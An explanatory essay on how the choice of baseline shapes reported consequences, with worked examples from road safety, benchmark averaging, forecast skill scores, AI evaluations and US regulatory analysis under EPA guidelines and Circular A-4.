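# Choosing baselines for predicted consequences, and how reference points affect judgement

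## What a baseline is and why a number needs one

A baseline is the state, projection or system against which someone compares a reported consequence. Forecasts of what a law, a road scheme or a new machine will do usually come as a plain figure, such as deaths per year or tonnes of carbon. The people who have to act on that figure cannot tell whether it is good news without a second number to compare it with, and the same forecast can be an improvement on one baseline and a deterioration from another. Economists who weigh the costs and benefits of regulations meet this problem early, yet Griffiths and Dockins (2018), in *Defining the baseline*, note that textbooks and journal articles often give it little attention.

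A hypothetical city is considering a road plan. Its engineers predict 60 road deaths in 2035 with the plan, compared with 80 a year today. If the city does nothing, they expect 55, perhaps because safer cars will have replaced older ones. (A plan can do worse than no plan if, say, it speeds up traffic to shorten journeys.) The best rival plan would reduce deaths to 50, and the national standard for such a city is 70. With the plan, the city would therefore have 20 fewer deaths a year than today, 5 more than if it did nothing, 10 more than with the rival plan and 10 fewer than the standard.

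A mayor who announces that deaths will fall by 20 and an opponent who complains of five extra deaths a year can agree on all these forecasts. The mayor would be wrong only to add that the plan will *save* 20 lives a year, because that means the plan causes the fall, and the engineers expect a bigger fall without it.

### The arithmetic

The predicted or measured figure is the value, *v*, which here is 60. The baseline is a state of affairs, and the corresponding quantity in that state is a second number, *b*. Greenhouse-gas accounting has separate names for the two. GHG Institute's *What is a baseline?* distinguishes the baseline scenario, a description of what would most likely happen without the intervention, from the baseline emissions. This distinction is also useful outside carbon accounting, since two engineers might agree that "no plan" is the right scenario for the city and still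 disagree about whether it means 55 deaths or 65.

The difference is *v* − *b*, the value minus the baseline, and the ratio is *v* / *b*. A negative difference is an improvement when the quantity is deaths, but a positive difference is an improvement when it is something people want more of, such as years of healthy life.

| Baseline for the road plan | *b* | Difference (*v* − *b*) | Ratio (*v* / *b*) |
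|---|---|---|---|
| Today's figure | 80 | −20 | 0.75 |
| No-action projection | 55 | +5 | 1.09 |
| Best rival plan | 50 | +10 | 1.20 |
| National standard | 70 | −10 | 0.86 |

If the baseline is above zero, the difference and the ratio show the same direction of change, but they can give very different impressions of its size. A small town that goes from 8 deaths to 6 has the same ratio as the city, 0.75, but two fewer deaths rather than twenty. Percentages are ratios in another form ("25% fewer than today", "9% more than if we do nothing"), so if the baseline isn't stated, readers can't work out either of the numbers being compared.

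### Five kinds of baseline

The most familiar baseline is a past or present state, used to measure how much things will have changed. The usual choice is the status quo, meaning the state of things now, before the action. People who run aid projects typically use the word in this sense. INTRAC (2024), a charity that supports development organisations, quotes the OECD's definition of a baseline as an analysis of "the situation prior to a development intervention". A past state needs a date, and sometimes the date matters a great deal. ISIpedia, an online encyclopedia of climate impacts, gives the example of the Volta River in West Africa, whose simulated flow averaged 1,454 cubic metres a second over 1961–1990 and 1,115 over the drier years 1986–2005. A hypothetical future flow of 1,250 would be a 14% fall from the first period's average and a 12% rise from the second's.

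A no-action projection is a forecast of how things will develop without the action. Analysts use it to estimate what difference the action makes. The US Environmental Protection Agency, EPA (2024), uses this kind of baseline in its guidelines for economic analysis, and defines it as the analyst's best estimate of what would happen if the agency never issued the regulation. It warns that comparing the world with and without a policy is quite different from comparing the world before and after it. In the city's figures, the change from today, −20, combines a fall of 25 that the engineers expect even without the plan and a rise of 5 caused by the plan.

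The counterfactual is what would have happened if nobody had taken the action. Nobody can observe it, even afterwards, which is why the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Glossary* (2014) describes the panel's baseline scenarios as "counterfactual constructions" that are not intended as predictions. The same entry shows that a "no action" baseline usually still includes some action. The panel's scenarios leave out new climate policies but keep those already in force, and may include those that governments have legislated or plan to adopt.

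A flat line on a chart can hide a policy that works, just as the falling line in the imaginary city hides one that does harm. National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways and main A roads, counts the people killed or seriously injured on them each year. *Lot 3* (2024), a review for the regulator by the consultancy CEPA, gives the forecasts in the company's draft plan: 1,828 such casualties in 2025, and 1,828 again in 2030 with the plan's safety measures. Compared with the 2025 forecast, the measures appear to achieve nothing. But the company also forecast 1,914 casualties for 2030 without them, largely because it expected traffic to grow. Compared with that projection, the measures prevent 86 casualties that year, though CEPA could not work out how National Highways had arrived at the 86.

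People use both senses of the word, sometimes together. The glossary entry in the American guidelines describes a baseline as "an initial, status quo scenario" and then says that in typical economic analyses it is the way the world would evolve without the policy. EPA economists presumably know which sense they mean, but a reader who sees only the word "baseline" in a summary may not. In the city, the two senses differ by 25 deaths a year.

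An alternative action is something else the decision-maker could do, and using it as the baseline shows what the city gives up by choosing this plan. This is related to what economists call opportunity cost, the value of the next best use of the same resources. The city could expect 60 deaths under the road plan, 55 if it did nothing and 50 under the alternative. Measured by deaths alone, the plan ranks last whichever single baseline the city uses, because subtracting the same number from all three totals doesn't change their order. Using different baselines for different options could change the order, so EPA tells analysts to compare every option with one common baseline when they rank them.

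A standard differs from these baselines because somebody set it as a rule. The figure of 70 doesn't describe a past, present or expected state of the city, so comparing the plan with it shows only whether the result is acceptable under that rule. A plan can meet the standard and still be a poor choice. The road plan, for example, would lead to 10 fewer deaths a year than the national standard allows, but it is the worst of the options being considered.

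A standard may also be defined relative to another baseline. The *Annual assessment of National Highways' performance*, published by the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, gives the company's target for 2025 as a cut of at least 50% from the average for 2005–2009. The regulator has adjusted that average because methods of recording injuries changed. CEPA reports that one such revision lowered the average from 3,206 to 3,136, and therefore the target from 1,603 to 1,568. The trade magazine Highways puts the actual count for 2025 at 1,875, or 37.5% below the baseline, which implies that the average was by then about 3,000. The company missed its target on all of these versions, but the size of the miss depends on which version is used.

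Targets with different baselines are hard to compare for the same reason. The Department for Transport's *Road Safety Strategy* (2026) aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on Great Britain's roads by 65% by 2035, from a 2022–2024 baseline. For England's main roads alone, the department has set National Highways a target of a 7.5% cut by the end of 2031, from the same baseline. The 7.5% target is less ambitious than the old 50% one, but the percentages exaggerate the difference, because the old target included a large fall that had already happened by 2022, when the new baseline begins.

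The last kind is the comparison system, an existing person, product, treatment, method or model whose results serve as the baseline. It shows whether the new thing does the job better or worse than something that already does it. It differs from an alternative action because it is already in use and has a track record, while the city's rival plan is only a proposal with a forecast. None of the road plan's figures uses a comparison system, but if the city were replacing the software that controls its traffic lights, the current software would be the obvious one.

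A difference from a baseline is sometimes easier to estimate than an absolute value. *MARIA* (2025), a framework for assessing AI systems that take over an existing process, starts from the requirement that the new system be no riskier than the one it replaces. It assumes that the correct answers needed to score either system on its own are often missing, because outcomes arrive late, are too expensive to collect or can never be known. Estimating the difference in risk between the two systems is then more practical than estimating the risk of each.

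Risk analysts call such a difference marginal risk, the risk that something adds relative to a stated baseline. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief on the practices of AI companies, contrasts it with absolute risk, the total amount. In the city, the absolute risk is 60 deaths a year, and the marginal risk is +5 relative to the no-action projection or −20 relative to today. The phrase "low marginal risk" therefore tells readers little unless the baseline is given. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models among the baselines used in AI, and calls the practice inconsistent. The same paper points to a similar, older principle in European transport regulation called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", under which a new system may bring no more risk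 than the existing state of the art.

### The stated baseline and the reader's reference point

An analyst can write down any of the five kinds of baseline, so anyone can look it up and the analyst can change it by editing a line. A reference point is the level a reader actually uses, knowingly or not, to sort outcomes into gains and losses, and an analyst can learn it only by studying that reader.

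Suppose the city's engineers follow good practice and compare the plan with the no-action projection. Their summary reports five additional deaths a year. One resident, who is used to hearing that 80 people die on the roads every year, sees the figure of 60 as a gain of 20. Another remembers a councillor promising 50 and sees a shortfall of 10. A third thinks that nobody should die on the roads, so the reference point is zero and every option is a loss, including the rival plan. The Department for Transport also names zero deaths and serious injuries as its long-term ambition. All three residents have read the summary correctly, but they judge the plan against baselines different from the one it uses. More precise forecasting would do little to bring them together, because they do not disagree about the forecast.

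*Muddying the Water?* (Maguire, Moore and colleagues, 2018) discusses surveys that ask people how much they would pay for an environmental improvement such as cleaner water. Most of these surveys use today's conditions as the baseline, even though a regulator will want to compare the policy with a future in which conditions may have improved or worsened without it. Today's conditions are a practical choice because respondents are more likely to know something about them, have fewer scenarios to keep in mind, and may not believe a description of a future that differs from the present. The paper also describes respondents who replace the survey's information about a policy's costs and results with their own beliefs, so people can use a different baseline from the one they are given without saying so.

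Psychologists and economists use the term reference dependence for the tendency to value an outcome by its distance from a reference point and not by its level alone, as when 60 deaths relieved the first resident and disappointed the second. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options differently. For example, the road plan's result might be described in one leaflet as 20 fewer deaths than today and in another as 5 more than if the city does nothing. If voters who already have all the figures back the plan after reading the first leaflet but reject it after reading the second, that is a framing effect. If voters have only the figures in one leaflet, their different choices could instead be due to the different facts they were given.

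## Which conclusions depend on the baseline

Subtracting the same baseline from every option, as in the road example, does not change their order. If two options lead to *v*₁ and *v*₂ deaths, the gap between their differences from a baseline *b* is (*v*₁ − *b*) − (*v*₂ − *b*) = *v*₁ − *v*₂, which does not depend on *b*.

| Option | Deaths a year | Compared with today (80) | Compared with the standard (70) | Compared with no action (55) |
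|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival plan | 50 | −30 | −20 | −5 |
| Do nothing | 55 | −25 | −15 | 0 |
| Road plan | 60 | −20 | −10 | +5 |

The rival plan ranks first in every column and the road plan last, and each plan differs from the next by 5 deaths. A city that only has to pick the option with the fewest deaths therefore doesn't need to decide which baseline is right.

The argument about forecasts can't be skipped, because doing nothing is an option as well as a possible baseline. If the engineers revise the projection for doing nothing from 55 to 65, that option drops from second place to last, while the two plans keep their order.

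### Signs, limits and percentages

Whether the road plan "saves lives" depends on the sign of the difference between its deaths and the baseline. The plan looks like an improvement against any baseline above 60 and a harm against any baseline below 60. A rule such as "approve any plan that lowers deaths" also depends on the baseline. Both plans pass when the baseline is 80, but only the rival plan passes when it is 55.

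Limits on added risk also depend on the baseline. Suppose the law forbids any plan that adds more than 3 deaths a year. The condition *v* − *b* ≤ 3 is the same as *v* ≤ *b* + 3, so the law caps total deaths at 58 a year if the baseline is the no-action projection and at 83 if it is today's figure. The road plan exceeds the first cap but is far below the second.

In a percentage change, (*v* − *b*) / *b*, the baseline *b* determines both the direction of the change and the unit of measurement. The road plan's 60 deaths are 25% below a baseline of 80 but 9% above a baseline of 55. The gap of 10 deaths between the two plans is 12.5 percentage points when the baseline is 80 and about 18 when it is 55. The options stay in the same order, because dividing every figure by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger.

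All of this assumes that every option is compared with the same baseline. Suppose the transport department compares its road plan with today and reports 20 fewer deaths, while the promoters of the rival plan compare theirs with no action and report 5 fewer. Both reports are accurate, but a reader who compares them will think the road plan is four times as effective, even though 10 more people a year would die under it than under the rival plan.

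*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) describes this mistake in computer engineering. Engineers who test rules for what a processor should keep in its fast memory sometimes divide each rule's result on several cores by its result on one core. With invented figures, a fast rule scores 100 on one core and 150 on several, a ratio of 1.5, while a slow rule scores 80 and 136, a ratio of 1.7. The slow rule gets the better ratio despite being slower in both tests. The fast rule has less room to improve because it reaches a bottleneck sooner.

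### Averages of ratios

A shared baseline can still change a ranking if analysts divide by it and then take an average. People who compare computers, for example, often time each machine on several tasks, divide each time by a reference machine's time for the same task (normalising), and average the results. The reference machine scores 1, and a lower score means a faster machine.

In the best-known example, system A takes 1 second on the first task and 1,000 on the second, and system B takes 10 and 100. These times appear in Smith's *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988). *Choosing the Right Mean*, a supplement to a computer-architecture textbook, works out what happens when each system in turn is the reference.

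| | A, seconds | B, seconds | A relative to A | B relative to A | A relative to B | B relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Task 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Arithmetic mean | 500.5 | 55 | 1 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 31.6 | 31.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By the arithmetic mean, the same measurements make B look 5.05 times slower than A when A is the reference, and A look 5.05 times slower than B when B is the reference.

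This happens because division gives the tasks different weights. With A as the reference, a second counts as 1 point on task 1 and only 0.001 on task 2, so B's loss of 9 seconds on task 1 counts as 9 points and its gain of 900 seconds on task 2 counts as 0.9. With B as the reference, a second counts as 0.1 on task 1 and 0.01 on task 2, so A's lead of 9 seconds counts as 0.9 points and its deficit of 900 seconds counts as 9. Making a machine the reference shifts the weight towards the tasks it is relatively quick at. Subtraction weights every second equally, so B finishes 891 seconds ahead whether an analyst subtracts A's times or B's before adding up the results.

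Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for normalised results. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. For A this is the square root of 1 × 1,000, and for B the square root of 10 × 100, so both come to 31.6. Normalising divides both means by the reference machine's own geometric mean, which leaves their ratio unchanged, so A and B tie whichever machine is the reference.

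But A needs 1,001 seconds to run both tasks once and B needs 110. The geometric mean doesn't reflect that B is 9.1 times as fast. According to *Choosing the Right Mean*, their total times would be equal only if task 1 ran 100 times for every run of task 2, which would take each system 1,100 seconds.

Smith calls the geometric mean consistent but "consistently wrong", and uses an example from Fleming and Wallace's paper in which it ranks the slowest processor as the fastest. Three processors run two programs that make up 60% and 40% of the work. Processor Y takes 10 units of time on the first and 80 on the second, a weighted average of 38, so it is the slowest (the others average 28 and 32). But its weighted geometric mean is 23.0, compared with 26.4 and 30.3 for the others, so it appears to be the fastest. Smith recommends combining the times first and normalising afterwards. The baseline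 is then a single number that divides every total, so it can't affect the order.

Nematallah defends the geometric mean for a different purpose. On one machine, a program in the widely used SPEC test suite takes 503 seconds and another takes 113, but that doesn't make the first 4.5 times as important. If a 10% improvement matters equally on every program, the geometric mean is the right summary, and no reference machine is needed because it cancels out. The two positions are compatible, because they suit different users. A buyer who knows which programs a machine will run, and how often, should add up the times. Someone who has only a sample of what unknown users might run can reasonably give equal percentage improvements equal weight, though the resulting score doesn't measure how long anyone will wait.

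Averages of ratios are still common, and the choice of baseline can still change the rankings they produce. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how much AI coding agents can speed up 32 scientific programs. Its main score is the arithmetic mean, across the programs, of the share of running time that an agent saves. Measured against the programs as supplied, an agent using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 40.1% and one using GLM-5.3 scored 39.7%. The researchers then used a stronger baseline, improving some of the programs' build and runtime settings without changing the code. Every agent's score fell, and GLM-5.3 moved ahead, 38.3% to 37.7%. Scoring the same programs again can change a result by about 1.5 points, so neither ranking is good evidence of which agent is better.

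### The chance of reaching a target

A target is also a baseline, and it can reverse a ranking when people judge options by their chance of reaching it. Suppose a charity can choose between an event certain to raise £50,000 and one with an even chance of raising nothing or £100,000. Both raise £50,000 on average.

| | Certain 50 | Even chance of 0 or 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | 50 | 50 |
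| Average minus a target of 40 | +10 | +10 |
| Average minus a target of 60 | −10 | −10 |
| Chance of reaching 40 | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of reaching 60 | 0% | 50% |

The averages tie with either target, as the subtraction rule implies, but the chances of success don't, because they don't reflect how far an outcome lies from the target. With a target of 40, raising 41 counts the same as raising 100, and raising 39 counts the same as raising nothing. Moving the target changes which outcomes count as successes, but it can't reverse the order of the options if one is at least as likely as the other to reach every possible level. For instance, no target makes a certain 50 more likely to succeed than an even chance of 60 or 100.

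Liu and colleagues also report how often each agent produced a correct program that reached a target speedup over the original. Two of the agents swap ranks each time the target rises.

| Target speed-up | GPT-6.1 Terra, share of tasks | GLM-5.2, share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 75.0% | 46.9% |
| 2 times | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| 5 times | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| 10 times | 3.1% | 9.4% |

GPT-6.1 Terra made modest improvements to many programs, while GLM-5.2 improved fewer overall but doubled the speed of more programs. Each agent had one scored attempt at each task, and the order at the two highest targets depends on two of the 32 tasks, so the later reversals may be due to chance.

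The reversals come from treating one level as the only one that matters. Economists use Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice under uncertainty to justify maximising expected utility (the average value of the outcomes to the person choosing). *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) showed that the same axioms also imply choosing the action most likely to meet an *uncertain* target. If the charity's target is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, whichever event it chooses, a certain 50 meets the target half the time. The gamble meets it whenever it raises 100 and never when it raises 0, which also works out to half the time, so the options tie again.

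Some researchers rank AI models by their win rate against one fixed baseline model, with another model judging each pair of answers. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that these rankings are highly sensitive to the choice of baseline. One reason is that a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Averaging over many questions made such circles rare, but the size of one model's lead over another still didn't carry over reliably from one opponent to the next. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) recommends a baseline of about the same ability as the models being ranked. If the baseline is far stronger or far weaker, nearly all the models lose to it or nearly all beat it, so the results don't distinguish between them.

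### Forecast skill scores

Weather forecasters often score forecasts against a baseline, because a small error may mean only that the weather was easy to predict. *Forecast verification*, a reference site by meteorologists and their colleagues, therefore distinguishes accuracy from skill, which is accuracy relative to a reference forecast. The reference forecast usually takes no expertise to produce. It may be the long-term average (climatology) or the assumption that the latest observation will continue (persistence).

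The usual formula is

skill score = 1 − MSE / MSE_ref

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the forecasts and what happened, and MSE_ref is the same quantity for the reference forecast. A perfect forecast scores 1. A forecast that only matches the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below zero.

| Forecast's error | Reference's error | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
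| 4 | 10 | 1 − 4/10 = 0.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 − 4/5 = 0.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 − 4/3 = −0.33 |

The forecast is the same in all three rows, so a forecasting service that wants a high score has a reason to choose a weak reference. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, reports general agreement that the reference should be the most accurate of the naive methods. Meteorologists had known for about thirty years that a weighted mixture of climatology and persistence is more accurate than either alone, but this had done little to change their practice. Murphy expected many published skill scores to fall if meteorologists adopted the mixture as the reference.

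Two forecasts of the same events rank in the same order whichever reference they share. Errors of 4 and 6 score 0.6 and 0.4 when the reference error is 10, and 0.2 and −0.2 when it is 5. When forecasts are for different places, the more accurate one can score lower. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) notes that a more predictable quantity has a better naive forecast, which is harder to beat. A forecaster in a steady climate might have an error of 2 against a reference error of 2.5 and score 0.2, while one in a changeable climate has an error of 4 against 10 and scores 0.6. The second forecaster is less accurate but scores higher because they improve more on the naive forecast.

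Using one reference for places with different climates can credit forecasters with skill they don't have. Hamill and Juras (2006) demonstrate this in *Measuring forecast skill* with an imaginary planet that has two small islands. The weather there is completely unpredictable, so the best anyone can do is to state each island's long-run probabilities. The event being forecast is a temperature above zero, and the islands' average temperatures are one standard deviation above and below zero. The event therefore happens on about 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. Forecasters who issue those figures every day know nothing specific about tomorrow and should score zero. If an analyst pools the islands, however, the reference forecast becomes 50% everywhere. The mean squared error is 0.1335 for the forecasts and 0.25 for the reference, which gives a skill score of about 0.47.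 The further apart the two climates are, the higher the score. Hamill and Juras suggest comparing each forecast with the climate of its own island and averaging afterwards. Competing forecasters on the same island should still share a reference.

Dividing by the reference's error also biases the skill score in small samples. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, considers two forecasters who are equally good by construction, so the true skill score is zero. With *N* forecasts each, the expected score is 1 − *N* / (*N* − 2), which for ten forecasts is −0.25. The reference forecaster looks better on average because a lucky run for the reference makes the denominator small, which raises the ratio by more than an equally unlucky run lowers it. The difference between the two errors doesn't have this bias. Wheatcroft recommends reporting the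 raw scores and their difference instead.

### Kinds of claim

A common baseline is one that every option shares.

| Kind of claim | Does it depend on the baseline? |
|---|---|
| A predicted total, such as 60 deaths a year | No |
| The gap between two options, such as 10 deaths a year | No |
| A ranking by difference from a common baseline | No |
| A ranking in which each option has its own baseline | Yes |
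| A claim of sign, such as "saves lives" | Yes |
| Compliance with a limit on added risk | Yes |
| The size or direction of a percentage change | Yes |
| A ranking by the arithmetic mean of normalised results | Yes, because the reference sets the weights |
| A ranking by the geometric mean of normalised results | No, but it can disagree with total time |
| A ranking by total time, normalised afterwards | No |
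| A ranking by the chance of reaching a target | Yes, unless one option is at least as likely to reach every level |
| A ranking by win rate against one competitor | Yes, it can change with the competitor |
| The size or sign of a skill score | Yes |
| A ranking of forecasts of the same events by skill score, with a common reference | No |

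## Comparing with the world without the action

Any before-and-after comparison splits into two parts, as the road plan's did:

after − before = (after − without) + (without − before)

Here "without" means the level at the later date if nobody had taken the action, so the action's effect is *after − without*. A before-and-after comparison gives the same answer only if the level would have stayed the same without the action. If a policy starts during an improvement or decline that would have happened anyway, the comparison wrongly counts that change as the policy's effect.

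Under American law, a company that spills oil or toxic waste has to pay for restoring the damaged resource to its baseline. The Joint Assessment Team's *Baseline* (2003), a presentation on assessing such damage, gives the legal definition of baseline as the condition that would have existed without the spill, which may differ from the condition before it. Suppose a river held 1,000 fish before a spill and holds 400 after it, but a drought would have reduced them to 700 anyway. The company is responsible for the loss of 300 fish, although the population fell by 600. If instead the river had been recovering and would now hold 1,200 fish without the spill, the company is responsible for the loss of 800.

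Even after an action has been taken, analysts have to estimate what would have happened without it. EPA suggests comparing regulated factories with similar unregulated ones, or using statistics to remove other influences. It also acknowledges that studies of how its own rules turned out are relatively rare. Before a rule takes effect, analysts have to forecast what will happen both with the rule and without it.

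### What a no-action projection must specify

When analysts describe a world in which an agency takes no action, they still have to predict what everybody else will do, starting with how fast the economy and the population will grow. Suppose an industry emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year and a rule would halve its emissions. If emissions would otherwise grow by 1% a year, the rule prevents 58 tonnes in the fifteenth year. With growth of 3%, it prevents 78. An analyst who assumes that emissions would otherwise stay constant will report 50. EPA notes that a rule is likely to have both lower costs and lower benefits if the industry is declining or moving overseas.

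Technology is harder to forecast. Factories may install cleaner equipment even without a rule because it saves fuel, in which case a rule requiring that equipment achieves less and costs less than it seems to. EPA tells analysts not to assume a great deal of innovation in pollution control while ignoring possible improvements in other industries.

The projection should also account for other regulations. EPA includes final rules, even those that haven't fully taken effect, but leaves proposed rules out of the main baseline because an agency may change or abandon them. It allows analysts to include a rule that is about to become final only if they are highly certain of its requirements and effects.

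The order in which an agency issues its rules can change what each appears to achieve. On 10 March 2005 the EPA issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which aimed to reduce sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power plants. The equipment that removes those gases also captures some mercury. Five days later the agency issued the Clean Air Mercury Rule and included the Interstate Rule in the new rule's baseline, so the Mercury Rule got credit only for the additional mercury it would remove.

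A smaller example shows why someone has to choose an order. Suppose speed cameras alone would prevent 10 deaths a year and lower speed limits alone would prevent 8. Together they would prevent 14, because some drivers would slow down for either.

| How the analyst assigns credit | Cameras | Lower limits | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras first, then limits | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Limits first, then cameras | 6 | 8 | 14 |
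| Each compared with a world that has neither | 10 | 8 | 18 |

Adding the measures in either order gives the right total, but comparing each one with a world that has neither counts four deaths twice. Effects estimated separately must sum to the joint effect, which EPA calls the "adding-up condition". EPA also says no order is theoretically correct when an agency issues several rules at once, so analysts should pick a reasonable one and explain it.

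Analysts must also decide whether to assume that people obey existing rules. Suppose a factory emits 50 tonnes although its current limit is 40, and a new rule would lower the limit to 30. The new rule removes 10 tonnes if the baseline is full compliance with the current limit, but 20 if the baseline is actual emissions, provided the factory obeys the new limit after ignoring the old one. EPA usually assumes full compliance, which keeps analysts from crediting the new rule with reductions that the old rule's analysis has probably already counted. Because that assumption can be unrealistic, the agency also allows a separate analysis that assumes partial compliance.

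EPA's baseline assumes that factories will obey the law, but for state governments it relies on a prediction of what they will do. If a state has a legal duty to set a water-quality standard and hasn't done so, EPA leaves the standard out of the baseline unless the state would act without EPA. EPA steps in because it expects the state to do nothing, so it can't assume in the same analysis that the state will obey the law.

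The time horizon can even determine whether the result is a net loss or a net gain. A rule might cost $10 million a year for five years and then produce benefits of $8 million a year for twenty. Without discounting, the net result is a loss of $10 million over the first ten years but a gain of $110 million over all 25. EPA gives the example of landfills, where a rule against leaks may cost money now and improve health many years later. The comparison should start when the futures with and without the rule begin to differ, which may be before the rule takes effect if firms prepare early.

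Practice has often fallen short of this. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, graded the baselines in 72 federal analyses from 2008 to 2010 and gave them an average of 2.4 out of 5. Four scored zero because the baseline was unclear or missing. Another 15 scored one because the agency had asserted a baseline without supporting analysis or evidence.

### Circular A-4 and its revisions

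The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, reviews significant regulations from EPA and other federal agencies. Its instructions to agencies for analyzing regulations are called Circular A-4. The 2003 version defines the baseline much as EPA does, and adds that a review of an existing regulation should generally use a baseline in which that regulation stays unchanged.

OMB published a draft revision in April 2023. Hay and Xie (2023) compared it with the original and found that it kept many of the same ideas about baselines, including the no-action projection and the instruction to consider changing markets, other regulations and compliance. The main change was a recommendation to use a "post-statutory" baseline in certain circumstances. Suppose Congress requires a cut of 30 tonnes and an agency chooses to require 50. The rule removes 50 tonnes compared with a world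 without the statute, but 20 compared with a post-statutory baseline, in which the agency does only what the statute requires. The 20-tonne figure is more useful for judging the agency's choice, and the public can use the 50-tonne figure to see what the statute and the rule do together.

OMB (2023) asked its peer reviewers about baselines, along with better-known subjects such as the discount rate. Some public commenters also discussed baselines. In *Comments for the Record*, the American Action Forum listed alternative baselines among a few matters that deserved special attention. A comment submitted in June 2023 dealt only with the baseline section. The commenter objected to the draft's term "analytic baseline", which suggests that the question has a technical and uncontested answer, and proposed "dynamic baseline" as a reminder that the baseline is a forecast. OMB kept its term, partly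 because present conditions sometimes continue, and the commenter replied that expecting no change is also a forecast.

The same comment asked OMB to give every agency common assumptions about population, economic growth, technology and climate, as it already does for the discount rate. Otherwise, the health department and EPA could forecast different futures for the country. It also pointed out that an agency can't work out how a flood-protection rule affects rich and poor households unless its baseline forecasts the flood risk of each group. Both points seem sensible, though any error in the common assumptions would affect every agency.

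The comments had little effect. In *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025) found no significant changes to the baseline section in OMB's final *Circular A-4* (2023), published that November. The one notable difference was that the final version replaced "pre-statutory" and "post-statutory" with "without-statute" and "with-statute".

The new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. That same month, President Trump signed *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), an executive order directing OMB to revoke the circular and bring back the 2003 version, which OMB did on 12 February. OMB's list of memoranda shows no further replacement up to late June 2026.

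OMB has since added instructions for applying Executive Order 14192, which requires agencies to identify ten regulations for repeal whenever they issue a new one, and told them to bring the total cost of their 2025 rules well below zero. Whether a rule counts as a burden or a saving can therefore depend on the baseline. Some permits, for example, expire every few years unless an agency renews them. Renewing one looks like an enormous saving compared with letting it expire, which might shut down an industry, but may save nothing compared with the previous permit. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*, says that the existing regulation is likely to be the right baseline in such cases, because agencies reliably renew these permits.

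Clark also limits the savings that agencies can claim for repeals. The savings from repealing a recent rule generally can't exceed the costs the agency projected when issuing it, unless credible new evidence shows that those costs were too low. Money that firms have already spent doesn't count, because a repeal can't recover it. Withdrawing a rule that the previous administration had only proposed may count towards the ten repeals, but the agency can't claim cost savings for it. Excluding those savings is consistent with EPA's practice of leaving proposed rules out of the baseline, but counting the withdrawal as a repeal is harder to reconcile with that practice, because a proposal doesn't bind anybody.

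### The Affordable Clean Energy rule

The most public test of these principles was a rule on carbon dioxide from coal-fired power plants. In 2015, under President Obama, EPA adopted the Clean Power Plan, which aimed to cut the power industry's emissions to 32% below their 2005 level by 2030, partly by moving electricity generation from coal to gas and renewable energy. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016 while opponents challenged it in court, and it never took effect.

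The Trump administration proposed a replacement, the Affordable Clean Energy rule, in August 2018. Under the proposal, states would set standards based on making individual coal plants more efficient, without having to shift away from coal. EPA's impact analysis used a baseline in which the Clean Power Plan was in force. By that comparison, the new rule would cause up to 1,400 additional premature deaths a year by 2030. These deaths would come from fine particles, which form in the air from gases that coal plants emit along with carbon dioxide. More coal would burn than under the old plan, so more people would breathe the particles.

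The agency's announcement of the proposal also used other baselines. EPA said that the new rule would cost industry up to $400 million a year less than the Clean Power Plan. It also said that the rule could reduce carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 by up to 1.5%, compared with a future without the Clean Power Plan. EPA's own estimates were that emissions would be higher under the proposal than under the plan, but a reader who combined the two claims might have concluded that the proposal was both cheaper and cleaner.

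EPA issued the final rule in June 2019, together with the formal repeal of the Clean Power Plan. The final impact analysis measured the new rule's effects against a baseline without the old plan. The rule now appeared to reduce carbon dioxide by 11 million short tons in 2030, less than 1% of the industry's emissions, and to bring net benefits of $120 million to $730 million a year.

| EPA's estimate | Baseline | Result |
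|---|---|---|
| Health, 2018 | Clean Power Plan in force | Up to 1,400 more premature deaths a year by 2030 |
| Cost to industry, 2018 | Clean Power Plan in force | Up to $400 million a year lower |
| Carbon dioxide, 2018 | No Clean Power Plan | Up to 1.5% lower in 2030 |
| Carbon dioxide, 2019 | No Clean Power Plan | 11 million short tons lower in 2030 |
| Net benefits, 2019 | No Clean Power Plan | $120 million to $730 million a year |

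Let *C* be the number of deaths with the Clean Power Plan, *N* the number with neither rule and *A* the number with the Affordable Clean Energy rule. Then

*A* − *C* = (*N* − *C*) + (*A* − *N*)

Here *N* − *C* is the effect of repealing the old plan, and *A* − *N* is the effect of putting the new rule in its place. The figure of 1,400 was an estimate of *A* − *C*, while the 2019 benefits correspond to *A* − *N*. Both estimates can be right, because a rule that is slightly better than no rule can still be much worse than the plan it replaces.

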